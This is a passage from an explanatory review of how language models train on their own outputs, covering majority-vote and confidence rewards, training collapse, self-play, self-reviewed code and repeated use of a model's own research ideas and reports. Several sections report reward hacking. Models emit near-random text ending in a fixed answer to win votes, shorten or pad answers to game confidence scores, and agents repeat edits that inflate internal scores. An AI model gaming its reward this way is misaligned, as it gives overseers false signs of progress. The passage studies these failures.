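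Some models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because they had learned to write answers in the required format. Calculating the gap requires the true scores, so developers cannot measure it directly on problems with no known answers, where they would most like to rely on self-checking.

### Sharpening

Self-checking can work even though it brings in no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as *sharpening*, in which training shifts the model towards the responses that it already scores most highly. The knowledge was already in the model, but ordinary sampling rarely produced it.

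For example, suppose a model starts its response with A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten continuations, and after B it always continues the same way. The most likely complete response is the one that starts with B, at 40 per cent, because each response that starts with A has only a 6 per cent chance. But a program that picks the most likely word at each step will start with A, so it will never find the most likely response.

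In their main analysis, Huang and colleagues score a response by the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives it. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the top-scoring response a probability of at least 1 − δ. The difficulty of getting there depends on *coverage*, the average over prompts of

1 / (original model's probability of the top-scoring response)

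If that probability is 1 per cent on every prompt, the coverage coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that if a method only samples from the original model and looks up its probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows at least roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes do better, if the problem has a suitable structure.

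The definition does not require the top-scoring response to be true. Whether it is true has to be tested, and the results are mixed. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step. But in the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues, at least one of the model's 50 leading candidates was correct for 60 per cent of matrices, while the candidate it rated most probable was correct for only 19 per cent.

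### Structure that rises and then falls

A filter can also preserve abilities that can't be measured against a single right answer. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) starts from research on how languages change as people learn them from one another. In laboratory experiments, languages passed down a chain of learners become more regular. They stay expressive only if the learners also have to use them to communicate, and otherwise they degenerate.

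Guo and colleagues ran a similar chain with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them, so errors could build up in the text but not in the weights. To measure structure, they tested how closely differences in the form of English sentences tracked differences in their meaning.

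| LLaMA-2 training text | Structure score at start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 70 per cent, chosen by task score | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70 per cent of the passages gave a final result of 0.33, about the same as no filter, so discarding text did not help by itself. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, produced the task score by testing whether the passages supported question answering, were consistent and kept their meaning when summarized. A separate test of how well the models handled new combinations of familiar words and structures showed the same pattern. Without a filter, accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.39 and then fell to 0.21, but it ended at 0.41 with the task filter.

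The initial rise is unlikely to have come from removing noise in the original text. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificial text that was already completely regular. Its score still rose before falling to 0.33, though only from 0.52 to 0.54.

Word forms also became more regular in all three languages tested (English, German and Turkish). In English, the share of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, as forms like "wringed" replaced forms like "wrung". The rise and fall in sentence structure was measured only in English. The larger model that did the filtering was also partly a teacher, so the result is not purely a bootstrap gain. But a short trial can mislead, because anyone who stopped the unfiltered chain after three generations would have recorded an improvement.

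### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether training with verified rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In the best-known sceptical result, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the original models with a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with very many. On this view, training concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already find, and causes the model to lose some others.

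Some results from Rahman and colleagues fit this view. With only eight training problems, a small Qwen model specialized in maths gained about 30 points on a standard maths test and 10 on a set of hard science questions. Eight answers cannot contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it used. A Llama model with less mathematical pretraining gained only 11 points on the maths test, and it reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 training steps, compared with 302 for the Qwen model. They also cite reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, which would be hard to explain if the model were learning from the verdicts on its answers.

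By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that much longer training produced solutions to some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. Rahman and colleagues found that training on eight problems also raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but 16 is too few to show whether training added solutions the original model couldn't reach. Song and colleagues' experiment, which used true answers as the filter, suggests that narrowing isn't inevitable when the filter is right, but it used fine-tuning on maths problems rather than reinforcement learning.

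Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. AlphaZero's random network gave some probability to every legal move, so in principle it could have played a perfect game of chess by luck, but nobody would say it already knew how to play. Or suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the task 35 per cent of the time. The training only made each step more reliable, but for practical purposes the model can now do something it could not do before.

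This route requires shorter problems that the model can sometimes solve and whose solutions can be checked. Mathematics and programming have many such problems. In research, a single step may be choosing a question or interpreting a surprising result, and often no program can mark that step right or wrong.

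## What happens when the model grades itself?

When no program can grade an answer, developers can still compute a reward from the model's own behaviour. Most of these self-graded rewards are either majority votes, which reward agreement among several answers to the same problem, or confidence rewards, which depend on the probabilities the model gave to the words of a single answer. Both assume that the model is more consistent or more confident when it is right. This is often true, so the methods tend to help at first.

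### Repeating a majority vote

In majority-vote training, the model samples perhaps 32 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the answer key. Training on that key changes the model, which then generates the answers for the next vote. Apart from the source of the key, this is the same as training with verified rewards.

Consider a problem to which the model gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent of the time, and various other answers 25 per cent of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a round of training would then do if it ran to its limit. It would multiply the probability of the winning answer by e^(1/β) and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here β is the strength of a penalty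 for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, the multiplier is e, or about 2.72, so the wrong answer's 0.40 becomes 1.09. The total is now 1.09 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.69, and the right answer's share falls to 0.35/1.69, or about 21 per cent. Further rounds give:

| Round | Wrong answer that leads | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
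| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The right answer becomes rarer in the same proportion as the other losing answers, because the vote does not distinguish between them. The average reward is the share of answers that agree with the majority, so it climbs from 0.40 to 0.99 while accuracy drops from 35 per cent to below 1 per cent.

The rule strengthens whichever answer starts ahead, so if the answer at 40 per cent had been the right one, the same calculation would have raised accuracy to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent.

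Real training moves more slowly, because it usually takes only one small step after each vote. The result of a vote also varies by chance. With 32 samples, the right answer in this example would still win the vote more than a third of the time, compared with about 3 per cent of the time with 1,000 samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this chance error from the error of a model whose most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce only the chance error, but in this example the right answer could win only because of chance error.

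He et al. also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its preferred answer, without changing whether that answer was correct. On two of the others, the preferred answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong.

Across many problems, this kind of sharpening can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose the right answer is the model's most common answer on 80 of 100 problems, and the model gives its most common answer half the time. Its accuracy is between 40 and 50 per cent, and perfect sharpening would raise it to 80 per cent. But this calculation doesn't explain why accuracy often falls again afterwards in experiments.

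### Accuracy rises, then falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra mathematical pretraining, and tested it on three sets of competition problems not in the training data. After training on 919 older competition problems, or on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, the model did about as well as one trained with the true answers. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

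On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 per cent of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued past two passes through the data. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random words followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This is optimal when answers are graded by majority vote, because the samples always agree.

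Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. This keeps most of the gain, but it makes developers depend on an outside check again.

He and colleagues used the same collection to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller general model. For a while, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked at least as well as rewarding agreement with the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They tested five self-graded rewards with different batch sizes, sampling temperatures, penalties and numbers of samples, and performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. Even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

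The confidence rewards failed in different ways. One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a twenty-word answer only 0.12, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two others average the model's uncertainty over the words, and the model lowered that average by repeating predictable text. A reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's word probabilities are from an even spread, degraded more slowly.

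In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reward harder to exploit. They note that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every problem. Their method instead rewards solutions whose intermediate steps already point towards the final answer, a pattern they found more often in correct solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2 per cent on a standard mathematics test, against 51.8 per cent when trained with true answers. However, the reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, and He and colleagues group it with majority votes.

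How long the rewards stay accurate depends heavily on the starting model. When majority votes set the rewards on the full DAPO collection, almost all the rewards were wrong by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, more than 80 per cent of the rewards stayed correct throughout. This last model did not collapse during the experiment and perhaps never would, although He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable.

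Rahman and colleagues got weaker results with 1,024 training problems. Majority votes helped only a model with extra mathematical pretraining. On science problems, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting.

Majority votes produced substantial gains in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only after two preparatory steps. The model first received 52 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of further mathematical pretraining, and was then fine-tuned on about 43,500 problems with written reasoning that led to correct answers. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not lead to these gains. The preparation included answers that someone had already checked, so the gains did not come from self-grading alone.

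### Is 128 problems a safe number?

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own grades for 600 steps, using random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems. Their widely cited finding is that self-graded training is stable on 128 or fewer problems and leads to reward hacking on 512 or more. They repeated the runs at three of the sizes with three random seeds. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse, and training on 512 always did.

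The finding is real, but it comes from one model, one source of problems and one training length. He and colleagues tested no size between 128 and 512. Shafayat and colleagues' larger model did well on 919 problems, and on 12,000 for the first two passes.

The runs that collapsed had trained less on each problem, although one might expect more repetition to make collapse more likely. Every run used 32 problems per step, for a total of 19,200 visits. A run visited each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in a set of 512, and barely more than once in the largest.

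He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

The majority vote could still be wrong when training was stable. In another run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on all of them, yet the model's accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had risen, so it must have learned something useful from the wrong votes.

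### How problems pull one another along

Ding attributes the effect of the number of problems to *coupling*, meaning that training on one problem also changes the answers to others. Some changes to a network affect many problems in the same way, such as a small increase in the tendency to answer 12. Every vote changes the parameters that have this shared effect, whereas a parameter that matters for only one problem changes only when that problem comes up.

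Ding's model is simple enough to solve on paper. Each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and p is the probability of plus. With three samples per vote, the average push towards plus is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when plus is more probable and negative when minus is more probable, and it shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain. If half the problems have p = 0.62 and the other half have p = 0.38, their pushes on a shared parameter are about +0.057 and −0.057, which cancel.

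If a chance fluctuation then moves every problem slightly towards plus, to about 0.65 and 0.40, the pushes become about +0.068 and −0.048. They no longer cancel, and the net push is towards plus, so a small shared bias grows. This happens as long as p lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside this undecided range, a shared bias dies out.

The outcome is a race. Each vote makes the model surer about its problem and moves the problem out of the undecided range. With more problems, each one gets its turn less often and stays undecided for longer, while the shared bias grows at the same speed as before. If the bias wins, all problems end up with the same answer. Ding derives the number of problems at which this begins to happen:

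N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

Here δ is the size of the initial fluctuation, λ is the strength of the coupling, F₀ is the push at the model's initial confidence, and F* is the push at the edge of the undecided range, about 0.096. Doubling the coupling cuts the number of problems to roughly a quarter. In simulations, the number ranged from 60 with strong coupling to 5,750 with weak coupling.

With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62 per cent, the simulated threshold was about 536 problems. In collapsing runs, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, which is chance level. The threshold is close to the range that He and colleagues found, but the match is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the value of λ.

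A better test used a small transformer that took six digits and predicted whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. When Ding trained it with majority votes, it often collapsed, and it did so more often with larger training sets. Ding then changed the network to process the digits once as given and once with the halves swapped, and to subtract the second result from the first. This cancelled anything that raised the output equally for every input, which removed the shared direction. The changed network never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias it happened in virtually every run.

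This is good evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in that network. However, the remedy depends on the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, and ordinary mathematics problems have no such symmetry. The theory also predicted individual outcomes poorly. One network that should have been stable according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the answers balanced overall. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a different rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

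*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for majority votes by a separate mathematical argument, which shows that with shared parameters, all inputs end up with one common answer. It proposes applying the updates only to the words of the reasoning, not the final answer, and proves that this removes the problem under its own assumptions.

### When wrong votes cancel

Coupling can also help. A training step combines the votes on many problems into one update of the weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems.

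A wrong vote does little harm unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. The combined push of 100 equally strong votes is 100 times as large as a single push if they all share a direction, but only about ten times as large if their directions are unrelated. Correct votes share a direction to some extent, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that are specific to individual problems.

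Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers on the same responses. They used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

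They then corrupted the true rewards. Reversing 20 per cent of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged. But when they reversed the same share by targeting long correct responses and short incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. It became slightly negative when they reversed about 30 per cent this way.

This may also explain a result from Rahman and colleagues, who replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the answers corrupted, while Llama models got worse with 50 per cent corrupted. Those wrong answers stayed fixed during training. In majority-vote training, however, the answer key changes with the model, so a growing bias also alters the key.

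Even in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each method, votes were not as good as true answers. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points and true answers raised it by 26. But the share of problems on which the majority of 64 samples was right rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes, while it reached 84.5 per cent with true answers. Most of the gain from voting was thus the kind that sharpening predicts. But 13 of 66 hard test problems on which the majority had been wrong gained a correct majority, about three times as many as chance would explain.

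The two theories conflict less than they appear to, since in both the danger comes from errors that share a direction. Wilson and colleagues measured only the beginning of training. Over steps 3 to 11, they found a slight common direction in the errors, which added up a little faster than unrelated errors would. Such a bias could be negligible at first and still take over later. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, although with batches one-sixteenth the size. Neither study followed a language model from the stage where its errors cancel to the stage where it collapses, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

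### Models that invent their own questions

All the experiments so far used questions that people had collected. Self-play systems generate the questions too. In the usual arrangement, described in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), developers start with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The challenger can make the problems harder as the solver improves, so the system generates its own curriculum.

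R-Zero and Absolute Zero, both from 2025, are well-known examples. R-Zero rewards the challenger model for questions that leave the solver model about 50 per cent confident, penalises repetition, and uses the solver's majority answer as the answer key. Absolute Zero also uses no outside data, but its questions are about code and it runs programs to establish the correct answers, which gives it an outside check that R-Zero lacks.

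Aiming for 50 per cent makes sense because the solver learns nothing from another vote on a question it always answers the same way. But a divided vote is the least reliable kind, and the solver may be divided because the question is ambiguous or has no answer. In Ding's model, 50 per cent is also the middle of the undecided range, and a challenger that adapts to the solver would keep supplying problems from that range. Ding did not study self-play, but the theory suggests that such a curriculum would make a shared bias more likely to grow.

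Some later systems change which parts are trained. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the challenger but still takes labels from the current solver's answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge model to score the responses, and retrains the judge inside the loop because a fixed judge might limit how far the solver can improve.

| System | Source of the questions | Source of the reward | Outside check on answers |
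|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Challenger trained in the loop | Majority vote of the solver | No |
| Absolute Zero | Model trained in the loop | Program execution | Yes |
| *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* | Generator without training | Combined answers of the solver | No |
| *J-Zero* | Challenger trained in the loop | Judge retrained in the loop | No |

Checking answers externally does not ensure that the questions are useful. For example, running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether predicting that output teaches the solver anything. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to question generators hacking their own reward. It adds that there is still no unified explanation of why such loops degrade.

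### From mathematics answers to research

We cannot tell from these experiments when self-grading would stop helping a research agent and start to harm it. Nearly all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tasks had a short final answer. A program can count votes for a short answer such as 12, but it cannot easily count them among 32 research reports that each reach a slightly different conclusion.

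An agent would more likely read its own report and judge it. He et al. tried something similar with arithmetic puzzles, in which the model combined given numbers to reach a target and then judged whether it had succeeded. They class this as an external reward, but the model does the checking, so it is self-graded. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then partly recovered, and true performance kept rising. These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, which helped. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

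A research agent's mistakes may also be more alike than wrong answers to unrelated mathematics problems. An agent that overlooks the same flaw in every experiment, or that always prefers a positive result, makes errors in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail in such cases, and their test with a common rule supports this. Nobody in these studies measured research agents' errors, though. However, an agent that runs code and measures results does not depend on self-grading alone, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that training can tolerate many wrong labels if enough of the others are right.

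An agent working on one project might train on only a few dozen problems, which would put it closer to the stable runs. But in the run where the votes on all 32 training problems ended up wrong, the model improved only on other problems. That is a good result for a mathematics model, because nobody needed the answers to the training problems, but in research those may be the answers people wanted.

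## How does collapse show up in code, research ideas and shared records?

A research agent's output can become input for itself or its successor in three ways. Its code can enter the successor's training data, its earlier ideas can shape its next proposals, and it can reread its own notes and reports. Researchers have studied how earlier ideas affect later ones in systems that propose and run experiments. The evidence on code comes from small models solving programming exercises, and the evidence on records comes from chatbot models answering everyday questions, so any conclusion about research agents from either is an inference.

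### Code reviewed by the model that wrote it

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of filtering programs before a model trains on them. The study used four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, each model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps.

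One version had no gate. The compile gate accepted any program that Python could compile, and a set of quality rules rejected short or repetitive programs. The other two gates used the model's own scores to keep a quarter of the 20,000 programs it wrote. The perplexity gate kept the programs that were most predictable to the model, and the AI reviewer kept those for which the model gave the verdict "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

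The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with hidden tests.

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile gate | Quality rules | Perplexity gate | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
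| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |

All 20 combinations ended well below the starting score. The same happened on MBPP+, a second set of basic problems, where StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no gate.

In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 90 per cent of the programs that passed the compile gate could run, compared with 33 per cent with no gate and 32 per cent with the AI reviewer. These figures probably overstate how many could run. In a separate analysis of 500 programs, Song, Cai and Zhao also counted a program as passing if it stopped because a library was missing. By that count, 89.4 per cent of the compile-gated programs passed in round 10, but only 11.4 per cent ran without an error.

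Another reported run, which used an execution filter, kept 25 per cent of the original score, while an ungated run kept 36 per cent. The filter's pass figures match those of the compile gate, so it may be the same gate under another name. None of the gates seems to have compared a program's output with the correct output.

Compiling shows only that the code follows the rules of the language. Take a function that should return the largest number in a list but always returns the first. It compiles and runs without an error. It gives the right answer for the list 9, 4, 2, so a careless test would pass it, but for 3, 8, 5 it returns 3. A filter that rejects only programs that don't compile lets all such mistakes through. If 10 of a model's 100 programs are correct and 10 of the wrong ones don't compile, the filter raises the share of correct programs only from 10 to 11 per cent.

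Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that stable training requires outside verification. Their results do not really support this, since the AI reviewer had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. But the ranking of the gates is also unreliable. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, SantaCoder finished with 17 solved using the AI reviewer and 13 using the compile gate. One round earlier, it had solved 10 and 16. The paper describes 200 attempts per problem, yet every score corresponds to a whole number of problems, as if the models had tried each problem once. In another test, the final score was 23 per cent of the starting level when none of a gate's decisions were reversed. Randomly reversing 5 per cent of them cut the score to 4 per cent of the starting level, but reversing 20 per cent left it at 26 per cent.

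Without a gate, more than 60 per cent of the total HumanEval+ loss came in the first round for three of the four models, whereas the sampling errors described earlier would build up gradually. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks outside the new data, and only a run of the same length on human-written code could separate this effect from sampling errors. The same effect might explain why adding 5 per cent of fresh, verified programs in each round did not help, leaving the model with just 18 per cent of its original score.

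The theory in the paper is more convincing than its comparison of gates. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the chance that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

p(c) × r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose the reviewer accepts everything the model tends to write with the same chance of 90 per cent. Then r(c) and Z are both 0.9, they cancel, and only p(c) remains. The review has no effect on training. Song, Cai and Zhao say their AI reviewer moved towards this "rubber-stamp" state, with acceptance scores rising as correctness fell. However, it always kept the top quarter by rank, so higher scores alone could not make it less selective.

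They also prove that self-review is safe if it stays close enough to a good outside reviewer. Suppose the two reviewers' chances of accepting any given output never differ by more than ε, and the outside reviewer accepts at least a share z of the model's output. The training sets they select then differ by at most ε/(z − ε). With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, this limit is 11 per cent. If the model gets worse and z falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 100 per cent, so it no longer rules out any difference between the sets.

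### Better average ideas, but no better best idea

An outside check is not enough to keep ideas varied. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes research ideas in plain words, and an automated executor turns each idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. One task was to improve the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics, which reached 48.0 per cent accuracy with the baseline method. The other was to train a small language model faster. The researchers fixed the evaluation settings after early versions of the system found ways to leak future words to the model.

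The researchers first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In each round, they gave the model some earlier ideas with their scores, and it wrote variants of the successful ones along with new ideas meant to differ from those it was given. Within ten rounds, the search found a method that reached 69.4 per cent in mathematics, slightly above the 68.8 per cent of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It also cut the training time in the second task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took less than 2.1 minutes.

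Si and colleagues' search beat sampling the same number of ideas independently, so the earlier results helped. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its best mathematics method in round 2, and GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas. The search also selected ideas using the same scores that were reported, so some of the gain may be luck. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning methods work on other data or at larger scale.

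They then used the experiment scores as rewards to train a different idea generator, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 in the speed task. But the best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend, even though they tried about 9,000 to 10,000 ideas per task in this training, compared with 500 to 800 per model in the search.

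The average reward may have risen because fewer ideas crashed, not because the ideas became better. An idea whose code crashed received a reward of zero. In the speed task, the reward was 1 divided by the model's final error, and the unmodified baseline would have scored about 0.307. If every working idea had equalled the baseline, an increase in the share that worked from 63 to 80 per cent would account for the whole gain. At the end of training, the average idea in both tasks still scored below the baseline.

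The ideas became more alike. In the first round of the speed task, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging model weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of the 128 were. The model also wrote less reasoning before each idea. Ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the training favoured short reasoning.

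This follows from rewarding the average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.31, while a bold one scores 0.33 one time in ten and zero otherwise. The bold idea averages 0.033, so training will suppress it. But a researcher who tried 128 such bold ideas would almost certainly find one that worked, and could then keep a method better than the safe one.

In the terms used here, this is a lasting loss of diversity but not policy collapse, because the true scores did not fall. Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model earlier results during training, rewarding longer output, and penalising similarity to the previous round's ideas. The penalty kept the ideas from becoming more alike, but the scores were not clearly better, and they stopped these trials early.

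The comparison doesn't show that search is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the two methods used different idea generators, and Qwen3-30B was the weakest of them. It also tested only part of a full loop, since reinforcement learning updated the idea generator but not the model that wrote the code.

Other working agents narrow their ideas even though their weights stay fixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten runs in which agents searched for training methods to correct known faults in models. The study sorted every proposal into one of seven to ten families of methods. Most runs settled on a single mechanism partway through, but the runs on privacy, faithfulness and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. On average, the work done after a run converged contributed about a fifth of the final score. Some convergence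 is therefore desirable, since an agent that has found a good method should refine it.

An agent can settle too early on one kind of solution. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), separate runs with the same model and starting point stalled at very different scores. Each run mostly stayed within its own "idea basin", a group of solutions that work in similar ways. The low-scoring runs had evidently not exhausted what the model could propose, because other runs of the same model did better. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related danger: an agent may repeat a few kinds of edit because they reliably raise its internal score, even when the underlying system has not improved. The search policy can also change during a run. The AIDE² system, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), started with a greedy policy and replaced it.

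### Would several different models have more varied ideas?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that different models often tend towards the same ideas, which would limit the benefit of using several. The study sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them by embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Average similarity between answers from different models was 71 to 82 per cent. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added a human comparison in 13 languages. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than those of two different people. The other eight pairs each included one of two very small models whose output broke down in languages other than English.

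However, two answers can have a high embedding similarity and still express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that, on 8 of 15 prompts, pairs of answers with different ideas had an average similarity above 0.7, the threshold used in the original study. The researchers also grouped answers by idea and found that the amount of agreement depended heavily on the question. The most common idea accounted for about 72 per cent of answers on the topic of change but only 23 per cent on nature.

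*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, 2026) applied 25 separate measures to 18 models and found that the models say similar things in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, successive models became more consistent with themselves but not more like one another.

None of these four studies measured research ideas. The closest evidence comes from *IDEAFix* (2026), which studied design problems. Certain prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but the models' solutions still clustered around digital technology. A team of different models would probably propose more varied research than copies of one model, but less varied than the number of models suggests. The agents may also influence one another. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats each research proposal from a group of agents as the product of their shared discussion rather than an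 independent sample.

### Reading one's own reports

An agent's answers can also narrow when it rereads its own writing. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when the model itself wrote some of those documents. Both work at Graphite Growth, a company with a tool for tracking AI prompts.

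Researchers collected 1,019 questions without a single correct answer, such as which Twitch streamers are the best, and web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI had cited when answering them. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using the available sources, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for later rounds. The researchers tested three designs, which differed in how quickly the new articles replaced the original pages.

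For questions about named things, Druck and Smith called a round collapsed if all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, every sampled pair of answers had to be a paraphrase, as judged by GPT-5.2. They report percentages for 12 experiments, and converting these back into counts gives:

| Design | Use of the new articles | Simulations | Collapsed in round 1 | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
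| Replace All, 10 rounds | Replace all sources every round | 158 | 20 | 141 |
| Replace One, 20 rounds | One replaces an original source every round | 368 | 26 | 321 |
| Search, up to 30 rounds | Join a pool from which a search picks ten passages | 1,002 | 80 | 754 |
| Total | | 1,528 | 126 | 1,216 |

The reported total of 1,216 collapses in 1,528 simulations, or 79.6 per cent, is correct. But 126 simulations met the definition of collapse in round 1, before the model had seen any of its own articles, so at least 1,090 must have collapsed later. When the researchers added none of the model's own articles, they saw only the usual variation between answers.

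A single self-written article had a surprisingly large effect. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 23 per cent of the questions about named things had collapsed after one source was replaced, compared with 29 per cent after all of them were. In that round, the model cited its own article 39 per cent of the time, other AI-written pages 9 per cent and human-written pages 7 per cent, so it was not simply favouring AI-written text.

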